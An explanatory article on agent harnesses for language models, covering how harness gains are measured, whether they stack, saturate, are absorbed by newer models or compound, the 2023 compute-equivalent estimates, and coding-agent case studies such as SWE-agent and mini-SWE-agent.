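# Agent harness improvements in AI: compounding gains or one-time multipliers

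## What a harness is and what can happen to its gains

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. On its own, a model cannot open a file, run a test or keep notes from one day to the next. A harness is the software around the model that makes these things possible. It includes the prompts, the tools, the record of work so far, the rules for retrying and stopping, and sometimes extra copies of the model that act as helpers. The model and harness together make an agent. Many researchers call the harness a scaffold. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) defines the harness broadly enough to include even the parser that picks the final answer out of the model's text.

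*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes that a harness is cheaper and quicker to revise than a model. A good harness can also raise a model's measured ability without retraining. How far these gains can go matters for forecasts of AI progress. If harness improvements accumulate, and AI systems learn to make them, progress could speed up without new chips. If each improvement fades when the next model arrives, harness work gives little more than a head start.

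### One bug, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a user reports that a Python library returns the wrong day for some dates in leap years and asks an agent to fix it.

The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, the bug report and a description of each tool. The model answers with some reasoning and a command, such as a search for the function that handles February. The harness extracts the command from this text, runs it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no damage), adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. Each turn has a reasoning step, an action and an observation. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) adopts this pattern, usually called a ReAct loop.

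Harnesses differ first in their tools. mini-SWE-agent, a commonly used minimal harness, supplies only a command line and does not shorten the conversation as it grows. Claude Code (Anthropic's coding product) and OpenCode add separate tools for files, long instructions and automatic shortening of the conversation, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). With only a command line, the model has to repair the date function through a shell command that rewrites part of the file, and a misplaced quotation mark can ruin the edit. An editing tool takes the old lines and the new ones, and immediately returns an error if the old lines do not match the file.

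By the thirtieth turn the conversation holds several long files and test logs, and it nears the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The harness then manages the agent's memory by shortening old outputs or keeping notes in a file, which can help or hurt. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) tested a bare 142-line harness on real bug reports. Most runs spent all twelve turns rereading long files. Once the harness shortened every output older than two turns and showed the agent a running status line, success on the development tasks rose fivefold and token use fell (a token is a word or a piece of one). But when *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added compression to mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs from scratch, the score of the model Qwen3.7-Max fell by 4.86 points. The paper attributes this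 to the shortened history losing requirements that the agent needed later.

When the model eventually reports that the bug is fixed, a minimal harness ends the run, while a fuller one continues it until the code has changed, compiles and passes a test.

The harness can also run the whole job several times from a clean copy and keep one result, such as the patch that passes the most tests. This helps only if the attempts fail in different ways. When Shah and Kathrotia gave their bare harness three attempts per task instead of one, its token use doubled, but it still solved 2 of 40 tasks. The long files had taken up too much of the context in every attempt.

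Finally, the harness can start a helper agent with an empty conversation and give it a narrow job, such as writing a test that fails on 29 February. The helper returns only a short report, which keeps the details out of the main agent's conversation. In Hu and colleagues' tests, helpers with jobs tailored to the benchmark gave the largest gain of any single component, 5.91 points for Qwen3.7-Max. Helpers with generic software development roles, such as architecture design, lowered the score.

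### Measuring a harness gain

Write M for a model, H for a harness and H0 for a baseline harness, usually a minimal one. P(M, H) is the score of model M running in harness H. The harness gain is then

P(M, H) − P(M, H0)

with the same weights in both terms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software issues, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). That is a harness gain of 9.5 points. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, accordingly calls the usual published figure a "model-plus-harness score".

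The subtraction doesn't show what caused a gain. In one experiment in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the improvement came from questions on which the starting harness had recorded no readable answer. Scores also vary from run to run, so careful experimenters average over several. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, particular pairings of the two, and noise.

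Percentage points are misleading near the ends of the scale. A model at 95% can gain at most five points, however good the harness. Researchers therefore often compare harness gains in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Going from 50% to 55% raises the odds of success from 1 to 1.22, a gain of 0.20 in log-odds. Going from 90% to 95% raises them from 9 to 19, a gain of 0.75. Both are gains of five points, but the second halves the failures. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, and they can make small differences look large. On a benchmark of a hundred tasks, the jump from 98% to 99% comes from a single task.

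A harness that makes more attempts also uses more inference compute, the computation needed to run a model rather than train it. Part of its gain may therefore come from the extra compute, and the baseline harness might have matched that part if given the same amount.

A gain also means little if the harness has been fitted to the test. Held-out tasks should play no part in designing or choosing the harness. Shah and Kathrotia kept three separate pools: 12 tasks for finding faults, 8 for deciding which edits to keep and 40 for the final score. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely. It reports that MiniMax M2.5's score rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on "held-out" tasks, but its procedure kept an edit only if the score did not fall on either those tasks or the others. Because the "held-out" tasks helped to choose the harness, the result probably overstates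 how well it would do on new tasks.

Gains can be much smaller on unseen tasks than on the tasks used to search for a harness. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic harness searches on four benchmarks. Excluding one flawed benchmark, the gain was smaller on unseen tasks in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in 8. Even a true held-out set can share a quirk with the search tasks. On a mathematics benchmark in the same study, one odd answer option was correct whenever it appeared. A very small model whose harness had learned to pick that option correctly answered all 53 test questions that included it, but only 22 of the other 71.

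### Stacking, saturation, absorption and compounding

Two harness improvements stack if together they give about the sum of their separate gains. Showing this takes four scores for the same model: the baseline, each improvement alone, and both together. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) adds up the effects of single components on agents' behaviour, rather than on their scores, to predict how agents behave with seven combinations of components.

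The combined gain from several harness components is often smaller or larger than the sum of their separate gains. In Hu and colleagues' study, better tools alone raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.57 points and task-specific helpers alone raised it by 5.91, a total of 10.48, but all the components together raised it by only 7.37. The study can't show whether the two best components interfere with each other, because the full set also included compression, which lowered the score by 4.86 points on its own, and no run combined only those two. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports the reverse for a small model with a ledger and a file of lessons. The ledger alone left the score within noise of the bare model, so testing one component at a time would have ruled it out, but the two together raised the score by 0.092 on held-out tasks.

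Saturation means that each further harness improvement adds less to a single model whose weights are fixed. Researchers can measure it by running the model in a series of harnesses and recording each one's gain over the one before. Hu and colleagues' scores suggest saturation only indirectly, because they compare separate designs rather than successive versions of one harness. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 in mini-SWE-agent, 50.25 with their handful of simple components, and only 52.33 in Claude Code, a full commercial product.

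Absorption needs two models. A newer model does by itself what the harness used to supply, so the same harness adds less. Suppose that model A has a successor B, and that both run in the same two harnesses:

| Invented scores | Minimal harness | Fuller harness | Harness gain | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 0.81 |
| Model B | 58% | 62% | 4 points | 0.17 |

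The better model adds 18 points in the minimal harness, and the better harness adds 20 points on A. Summing the two gains predicts a score of 78%, but the better model in the better harness scores 62%. A forecast that extrapolates model progress and harness progress separately, then sums them, would count those 16 points twice. The log-odds column is needed because a gain measured in points could also shrink just because scores are nearing 100%.

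Something like this has happened on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Hu and colleagues used its public leaderboard to compare fuller harnesses with mini-SWE-agent. SWE-agent led by 9.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 4.07 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and OpenHands' lead fell from 13.60 to 5.47. SWE-agent's gain also fell in log-odds, from 0.39 to 0.18, so the benchmark's ceiling does not explain the drop. Yet on two newer benchmarks with more open-ended work, the product-level harness OpenCode helped the stronger models more than the weaker ones. Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically on bug-fixing tasks, in which case absorption would depend on what the training covered.

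A stronger model can make one part of a harness unnecessary while another remains useful. In Shah and Kathrotia's bare harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash declared its work finished without having changed any code, and a check on exit fixed this. The stronger Gemini 4 Argon did not make that mistake even in the bare harness, though it still used up its turns on long files. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* proposes that parts that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary, while parts that manage context or divide up the work may remain useful. It adds that a task longer than the context window will always need some harness. *DarwinX* (2026) calls obsolete parts that have not been removed "dead weight".

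The same notes add that stronger models make more ambitious harnesses possible, so the absorption of one harness doesn't show whether harness work is losing value. If an engineer built a new harness for model B that scored 78%, the old harness would still have lost most of its value, but harness work would again add 20 points. Measuring how much harnesses add at a given date requires testing each model with its best harness, because testing an old harness on a new model measures only absorption.

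Compounding means that improved harnesses make the next improvement easier to find, so that gains per round hold steady or grow. Successive improvements alone do not show compounding. If four rounds add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, each harness beats the one before, but at that rate all later rounds combined will add only one more point. To show compounding, an experimenter has to spend equal effort on each round and find that the gain on held-out tasks does not shrink. Effort has to be equal because a search that doubles its budget every round could produce steady gains while the gain per token halves. Models of an AI takeoff, in which AI systems speed up AI research, represent the same question with a returns parameter, r.

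For gains to compound, one improvement must also help produce the next. In most of Ding and colleagues' experiments, a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote the harnesses of weaker ones. The weaker agents got better at their tasks, but those gains did not make Opus a better editor. In Self-Harness, the model proposes edits while running in the harness it is editing, so a good edit could in principle help it find another. A direct test would compare this loop with a second one that has the same budget but always runs the editor in the original harness. If both improve at the same pace, the better harness is not helping the editor find further gains.

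### Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin. He argued that computing power hardly changes during a single project, so building in human knowledge looks like the way to make progress. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that keep it from using that computation. Chess programmers who had encoded human understanding of the game lost out to massive search in 1997, and the same happened in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In each case, the built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped producing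 gains, and eventually held back further progress.

Much of a typical harness is knowledge of this kind. For example, an engineer who sees an agent fail may write a step-by-step procedure or add a rule against repeating the same command. Sutton's history suggests that the gains from such parts will level off and that later models will make them redundant.

But Sutton names two methods that keep improving as computation grows, learning and search, and a harness can be a way of doing search. A harness that has a model attempt a bug fix ten times and uses a test to choose among the attempts is searching over patches. Harness evolution, an automatic loop in which an AI reads an agent's results, edits the harness, tests it and repeats, is a search over harnesses, and it meets Sutton's requirement that the searching be done "by our methods, not by us". Advocates of large harnesses and advocates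 of small ones can therefore both cite the essay, which counts against a harness full of instructions and in favour of one that turns more computation into better answers. Sutton's evidence is a handful of histories, and the essay doesn't estimate how long the hand-built stage lasts, which anyone deciding whether to build a harness this year would want to know.

An automatic search can also produce the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns against. One of the searches that Ding and colleagues examined built a harness for a very small Qwen model on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in a simulated home. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and succeeded on every task used in the search. It contained a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them, and it never called the model.

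## The 2023 estimate of what add-ons are worth in training compute

Comparing add-ons across benchmarks requires a common unit, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to supply such a unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They examined fourteen published techniques for improving a model after its initial training and sorted them into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution selection and data generation. Most of this is harness work, though some tools and answer-checkers need a little extra training, and data generation changes the model's weights.

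The 2023 estimate uses training compute as its unit because scores tend to rise fairly predictably as it grows. An add-on's compute-equivalent gain is the multiple of training compute that would have raised the score as much as the add-on did.

### How the calculation works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score p without the add-on.
2. Record the score p* of an equally trained model with the add-on.
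3. Use the scores of plain models of different sizes from the same family to estimate C′, the compute at which a plain model would reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they estimated C′ from other people's results, which often gave only a minimum. In one case, a small GPT-3 model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a verifier (a second model trained to rate answers) picked the one to submit. This beat the largest GPT-3 model, which took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

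When they had scores at several sizes, they could draw a line through them. Their estimate for a later kind of verifier shows how. Developers had trained earlier verifiers on whether each solution reached the right final answer. For the new one, people marked every step of the reasoning, and the verifier learned from those marks. The change raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 points, from 52% to about 60%. With the older kind of verifier, a model that had used roughly 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then 20 points correspond to a factor of 200, and 8 points correspond to

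200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The better verifier was therefore worth about 8× in training compute. The line is based on two models, and the exponent magnifies small errors in the gain. A gain of 10 points instead of 8 would have given 200^(10/20), or about 14×.

### The range of the estimates

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 5×, and several by more than 20×. The table gives one of their examples for each type of technique.

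| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which gets the model to write out its reasoning | over 9× on several benchmarks | none | 10× |
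| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | over 10× on short coding problems | none | 80× |
| Solution selection | A verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26× on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data generation | Training on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | over 22× on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | unchanged |

The low-end estimates were for techniques for choosing among AlphaCode's programs (about 6×) and fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text (about 5× on general science questions). Fine-tuning on the same text was worth more than 67× on harder mathematics. The largest estimate, above 3,900×, was for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations and preferences. But it was based on how often people preferred InstructGPT's answers, which is what the training optimised. InstructGPT gained nothing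 on many standard language benchmarks.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collaborated on the paper, published a summary under the same title. Its main claim was that some add-ons offer gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. That cost covers only one-time compute and excludes staff time and inference compute, which rose a hundredfold or more for some techniques. Training the step-by-step verifier took about 0.001% of the model's pre-training compute, but it needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each.

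### Where the measure fails

The estimates depend heavily on the benchmark. LATS was worth more than a 10× increase in training compute on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and about 400× on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Davidson and colleagues call the HotpotQA figure very uncertain because it too comes from a line through two points.

The estimates also depend on how well the comparison models were trained. The figure of more than 9× for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which, with 540 billion parameters, was trained on too little data for its size. A better-trained model of that size would have scored higher, which would have lowered the estimate. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models, they got between 1.2× and 2× on seven of eight datasets.

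On the eighth dataset, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula produced 0.05×, which would mean serious harm. The formula failed because, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so there was no upward curve to read the gain from. More often, the formula overestimates the gain, because almost any add-on looks enormous where extra compute barely improves the score. A straight-line fit for cleaned data plus majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers) gave 1,200,000× on one mathematics benchmark, which Davidson and colleagues found implausible.

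The calculation is impossible for many agents, because no amount of training compute would let a bare model run code or browse the web. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for several scaffolding techniques and suggested comparing agents with other agents instead. This is a serious gap for assessing harnesses, because the most valuable ones make new tasks possible.

They argued that many noisy estimates can still be informative together. That works if the errors cancel out, and some of these probably don't. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best, which pushes the estimates up. But many of the figures are minimums, so the true values could be higher.

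### Whether the gains multiply

Davidson and colleagues doubted that add-ons stack perfectly, but they had too little data to test this. With perfect stacking, compute-equivalent gains would multiply, so three techniques worth 10× each would together be worth 1,000×. They doubted this because the product of a few ordinary gains quickly becomes implausibly large. One of their cases does show techniques added one after another to a single model. AlphaCode's developers made six changes to a model with a billion parameters, and its success rate went from 6.7% to 12.2%, rising after only three of the six changes.

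In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to turn these results into a trend as part of risk-assessment work for SaferAI. They wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people built better add-ons for it. To combine two add-ons, they multiplied the larger gain by the smaller one raised to a power between 0 and 1, called its composability. Few-shot prompting (putting solved examples in the prompt) was worth 26×, and chain of thought about 3×. With a guessed composability of 0.5, the total was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45×, instead of 78×.

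The 2023 estimate combined the gains from five types of add-on by counting the largest in full, raising the next largest to the power 0.6, the next to 0.6², and so on. The combined gain grew about tenfold a year. But the 0.6 was a guess, and other values the paper treats as defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, gave growth of 4× to 40× a year. The paper cautions against taking the tenfold figure too seriously.

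Lifland and colleagues had one piece of evidence that add-ons combine well. On HotpotQA, they estimated that LATS alone was worth about 400× training compute and the ReAct loop about 4×. Multiplying the two gives 1,600×, and they estimated about 1,850× for both together. However, Davidson and colleagues treated the 39-point difference behind the 400× figure as the lead of LATS over ReAct, not its gain alone. If that reading is right, the figures don't show two separate gains combining. Lifland and colleagues had said they were unsure about the interpretation.

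They found evidence on how add-ons combine "surprisingly absent from published research literature" and concluded that only experiments could supply it. They also came to think that the compute-equivalent gain had serious flaws, and tentatively recommended that future work track raw scores instead. Some of the apparent growth came from newer add-ons using more inference compute.

### What models have since learned to do themselves

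The 2023 figures are mostly for models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which came before today's reasoning models. Newer models already include some of the gains that add-ons used to provide, so applying the figures to a 2026 model would count those gains twice.

Step-by-step prompting is the clearest case. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times with an instruction to think step by step and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly. Thinking step by step improved the average performance of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering without being told to, gained much less. The instruction improved o3-mini by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance by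 3.3%, and made responses take 20–80% longer.

Worked examples in the prompt can now lower a model's score. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 on school mathematics problems. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematical reasoning, scored 83.8% when it saw only the question and at most 74.2% when the prompt included worked examples from the dataset. Examples that Mathstral had written itself left its score almost unchanged, which fits the paper's explanation that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts the model. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Mathstral's score by 2.3 points and that of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, by 14.1. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that already contains step-by-step solutions.

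Davidson and colleagues noticed that chain of thought helped larger models more, and they expected new add-ons to become possible as models grew. The pattern changed when developers began training models directly for reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the minimum model size at which chain of thought works is falling as developers fine-tune models for it.

Models also seem to have learned basic tool calling in training, though the evidence is thinner. Toolformer needed special training to use a calculator, whereas current models commonly come with a built-in format for requesting tools, though the harness still has to carry out each call. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared this native tool calling with three other set-ups on 15 simulated retail customer-service tasks. ReAct prompting, in which the model writes its reasoning and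 actions as ordinary text, came last for all three models tested. GPT-4o completed 10 tasks with native tool calling and 6 with ReAct. With one attempt at each of 15 tasks, the size of that gap is very uncertain, but the result is what we would expect if the models had learned tool calling in training.

Scaffolding still adds a lot compared with a model answering on its own. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini and tested them on four benchmarks of reasoning about other people's minds. Every combination of harness-writing model and platform substantially beat plain GPT-5.4-mini, and many beat the stronger GPT-5.4 without a harness. Davidson and colleagues got their minimums from the same kind of comparison, but converting these results into a compute ratio would require knowing each model's training compute. *GVS5H* (2026) reports a similar result for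 coding, using a harness that makes a plan and then runs up to ten rounds of work. The harness improved every model's accuracy while using about three times as many output tokens, and GPT-5.6-Luna with the harness matched a single call to GPT-5.6-Terra at less than half the price.

Switching between working harnesses may add far less. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three coding harnesses. On the 642 tasks that every run attempted, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, against 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task itself. The harness had a bigger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the harness Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Even mini-SWE-agent provides a command line and a loop, so these results are compatible with a large gain from having any harness at all.

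Models have taken over part of solution selection. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to revise their own answers, which works best on easier questions. On harder ones, generating several answers helps more, and a harness still has to run the attempts and choose among the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that voting among several chains of thought typically adds 10–20 percentage points over a single chain, and that most modern reasoning models build on both chain of thought and voting. Davidson and colleagues had already suspected that voting was a "one time gain", because there may be no much better way to choose among answers.

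Data generation changes the model itself, so its benefits end up in the weights. Developers now fine-tune models on written-out reasoning, and *LLM Post-Training* reports that this makes their answers more step-by-step. The 2023 figure for self-written coding puzzles came from comparing the trained model with one that had received no fine-tuning for coding. Davidson and colleagues warned at the time that the gain would be smaller against a stronger baseline, and current coding models are much stronger.

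## Coding agents: elaborate interfaces replaced by short loops

Coding agents have a longer record of harness gains than most prompting techniques, because the same research group built an elaborate harness in 2024 and a very short one a year later. Several companies have also published accounts of what they removed from their harnesses.

### SWE-agent's interface

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty language models have in editing files from a bare command line. Human programmers use code editors for this, so the group built a similar tool for a model and called it an agent-computer interface.

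The interface had its own commands for searching, reading and editing. If a search found more than 50 results, the interface showed none of them and suggested narrowing the query. A viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers. To edit, the agent gave a range of lines and the replacement text. A linter, a program that checks code for errors, then examined the change. If the edit had broken the syntax, the interface discarded it and showed the agent the error. The harness also collapsed each output older than the last five into a single line.

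Yang and colleagues tested the interface with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports, and then changed one part at a time.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% |
| No demonstration in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Old outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
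| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell, with a demonstration | 11.0% |
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 7.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points comes from comparing the full interface, whose prompt included a demonstration of a bug fix, with a plain shell whose prompt had none. The gain is 7.0 points when both prompts include a demonstration and 9.0 when neither does. Extra inference compute probably explains little of the gain, since a solved task cost $1.67 on average with the interface and $1.46 with the shell.

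The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent did slightly worse than in a plain shell, even though it still had the viewer and the search commands. On the full benchmark, more than half of GPT-4 Turbo's runs included at least one edit that the linter rejected, and after one failed edit the chance of eventually getting an edit through fell from 90.5% to 57.2%. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because a score of 18% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about two points.

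A search tool that Yang and colleagues modelled on those in human code editors hurt performance from the start. It showed one match at a time and let the agent step to the next. Agents stepped through every match until they ran short of money or context, and they solved fewer tasks than agents with no search tool.

### mini-SWE-agent

The group later asked whether an agent a hundred times simpler could work nearly as well, and built mini-SWE-agent in response. Its main loop is about 100 lines of Python. According to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), it extracts each shell command from the text of the model's reply instead of using native tool calling.

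mini-swe-agent drops the viewer, the edit command, the linter and the search commands. It also drops the persistent shell session, according to SourcePulse's *mini-swe-agent by SWE-agent*. Each command runs in a fresh process, so changing folders in one step has no effect on the next. This makes the agent easier to sandbox and debug.

With Claude Sonnet 4, this loop solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the same benchmark. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model in a harness it never released. A year earlier, in 2024, a plain shell had been the weak baseline, solving 11% of a different set of tasks. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the project's page for a later version, reports more than 74% with Gemini 3 Pro.

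The group's explanation is that companies in 2024 tuned their models mainly for chat, so the models needed an elaborate harness to do useful work, whereas by 2025 companies were training models for agentic coding. The newer models absorbed only part of the elaborate harness's advantage. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank to four points, which is close to the five-point gap with Anthropic's private harness.

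SWE-bench now uses the short loop to compare models. Every model in its separate "Bash Only" comparison runs in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models.

### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

Human annotators had checked that each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had a clear description and correct tests. But in February 2026 OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, published an audit concluding that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), which rates the benchmark "Flawed", reports the audit's two main findings: leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models often failed (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions.

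Both faults affect the evidence on harnesses. If the tests reject correct fixes, scores stop rising well short of 100%, which narrows the differences between good harnesses. Memorisation could also be mistaken for absorption. A model that has already seen the fix needs less help finding the right file, so a search tool would look redundant even if the model were no better at searching. Some of the progress of short loops between 2024 and 2026 may therefore come from memorisation, and these scores can't show how much.

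### Obsolete parts and parts that never helped

A builder may remove part of a harness because a newer model no longer needs it, or because it never helped and nobody had checked. Testing both the older and newer models with and without the part would show which, but few builders publish such a test.

The clearest case of a part becoming obsolete is in a 2026 Anthropic post by Prithvi Rajasekaran on harnesses for building whole applications. An earlier harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Summarising the conversation did not stop this, so the harness cleared the window between sessions and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency, so Rajasekaran removed the resets and ran the agent in one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed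 Agents* repeats the example as a warning that harnesses contain assumptions about a model's weaknesses and that these assumptions become outdated.

His new harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the code in "sprints" of one feature each. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, and sent the work back if it fell below a set standard. Rajasekaran tested the harness and a single agent on the same request, for a retro game maker. The single agent produced a game that did not respond to the controls, while the harness produced one he could play. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the harness took six hours and cost $200.

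Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. His first attempt cut it back radically and failed to match the original. He also struggled to tell which parts had mattered, so he switched to removing one at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6 he could drop the sprints, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. He kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and built an application with fewer features. He kept the evaluator too, but moved its check to the end of the build. The evaluator had become a waste of money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but on harder ones it still found real gaps, such as a record button in a music program that did not record anything.

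This account is weaker evidence on sprints than on resets. Rajasekaran does not describe a run of Opus 4.5 with only the sprints removed, so Opus 4.5 might have managed without them too. He also judged single applications by using them, without scores or repeated runs.

The web-hosting company Vercel had an internal agent that answered employees' questions by writing database queries. Andrew Qu's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (Vercel, December 2025) shows code for the old version with 17 tools, including tools for finding how tables join, planning a query and checking its syntax. The new version has two, one for running shell commands and one for running the finished query. On five test questions, successes rose from four to five, average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and token use fell by 37%.

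One extra success in five could easily be luck. The averages also look unreliable. The post mentions a failed run of 100 steps under the old version, which would by itself bring the average over five questions to 20 steps, but the post gives about 12. Still, the drop in time is large. Both code listings use Claude Opus 4.5, so the comparison suggests that the extra tools were holding that model back. It is unknown whether they had ever helped an earlier one. Qu adds that the new design worked only because Vercel had already written clear, consistent files describing its data. So some of the knowledge the old tools supplied was still available in files the model could read.

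Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, had rebuilt its framework four times when it published *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. Each time, its engineers had found a better way to arrange what the model sees. By the time of a later webinar with Yichao "Peak" Ji, who designed the framework (*Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*), the company had rebuilt it five times, and its largest recent gains had come from removing things. Better design explains the first four rebuilds at least as well as better models do. Manus chose to work on context instead of training its own models partly because Ji had trained specialised models at a previous company, and GPT-3 had made them irrelevant overnight.

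### Thirty-five releases with one model

The builders' accounts mix changes to the harness with changes to the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied only the harness. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, with Qwen3-Next-80B on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each release attempted every task twice, for 3,500 runs in all.

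The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%. It peaked in some of the earliest releases, and the correlation between release order and success was weak (0.21, p = 0.23). Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of each task had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model again on every turn, so the longer prompt adds to token use each time.

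Some of the variation in success between releases is noise. The two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies that chance alone gives a release's score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. With that much noise, the best and worst of 35 identical releases would differ by roughly ten points. The actual difference was 16, so some releases probably were better than others, though by less than the range suggests. The results also don't rule out a slow improvement, because with only 35 releases they are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5.

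Some changes increased token use as soon as they shipped. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, the developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Token use rose by 52%, while success stayed at 26%. Both changes passed all of the project's more than 300 automated tests, none of which ran the agent on a coding benchmark. Users of coding agents notice such regressions, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that users usually blame the model.

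The missing benchmark tests also limit what the study can show about harness improvement. Qwen Code's developers were building a product, and much of their work could not raise a bug-fixing score. The largest single change added 14,550 lines to restructure how the program streams its input and output, and another translated the user interface. The study shows that ordinary product development left the score roughly flat, but a deliberate effort to raise it might have succeeded. Releases with a larger share of new-feature code tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.44), but they also used more tokens.

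The set-up may have disadvantaged the later releases in two ways. Each run had a ten-minute limit, which leaves less room for an agent that takes more turns. The authors also point out that a stronger model might handle a long prompt better than Qwen3-Next-80B, which solved under a third of the tasks.

### What models can't supply from their weights

Some builders expect models to take over nearly everything that harness logic does. Qu wonders whether the best agent architecture is almost no architecture, and he advises developers to build for the model they will have in six months. The mini-SWE-agent group has built its agent on a similar expectation. On its project page, *mini-swe-agent*, the group claims that its short loop beats Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) on a benchmark called DeepSWE.

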